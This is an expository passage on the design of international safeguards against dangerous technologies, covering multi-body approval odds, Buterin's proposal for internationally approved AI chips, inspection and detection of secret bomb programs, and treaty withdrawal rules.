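Requiring several bodies to approve each use of force creates a similar trade-off. Suppose each body has a 10 percent chance of approving an abuse of power and a 90 percent chance of approving an action that is really necessary, and they decide independently:

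| Approval needed from | Chance an abuse goes ahead | Chance a necessary action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 90% |
| All three bodies | 0.1% | 73% |
| Any two of three bodies | 2.8% | 97% |

Requiring all three bodies to agree gives the best protection against tyranny but blocks more than a quarter of necessary actions. Requiring only a majority protects against tyranny better than a single body does and blocks fewer necessary actions. This advantage disappears if one superpower appoints all three bodies.

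In a January 2025 essay, Buterin suggested a different safeguard, under which powerful AI chips might need weekly approval from three international bodies. Each approval would cover every chip in the world or none, so the bodies could not favor one country's computers over another's, although the threat of stopping them all would still give the bodies influence.

A weak authority fails if a state can break the rules faster than others can respond. Suppose inspectors have a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a secret bomb program. They have a 76 percent chance of finding it in time if the bomb takes four years to build, but only 30 percent if it takes one. Baruch warned that a state might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing one of the authority's own plants. His plan made detection easier by allowing only the authority to run dangerous plants, so the existence of any other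 such plant would prove a violation.

A treaty's withdrawal rules also matter. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A notice period of several years, with inspections continuing throughout, would still let states leave but give others time to react, provided the departing state let the inspectors stay.

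These safeguards work best for nuclear weapons, which require material that is hard to make, such as plutonium. An engineered virus needs no material as hard to make, so an authority responsible only for dangerous pathogens might still have to inspect ordinary laboratories, hospitals and vaccine factories all over the world.
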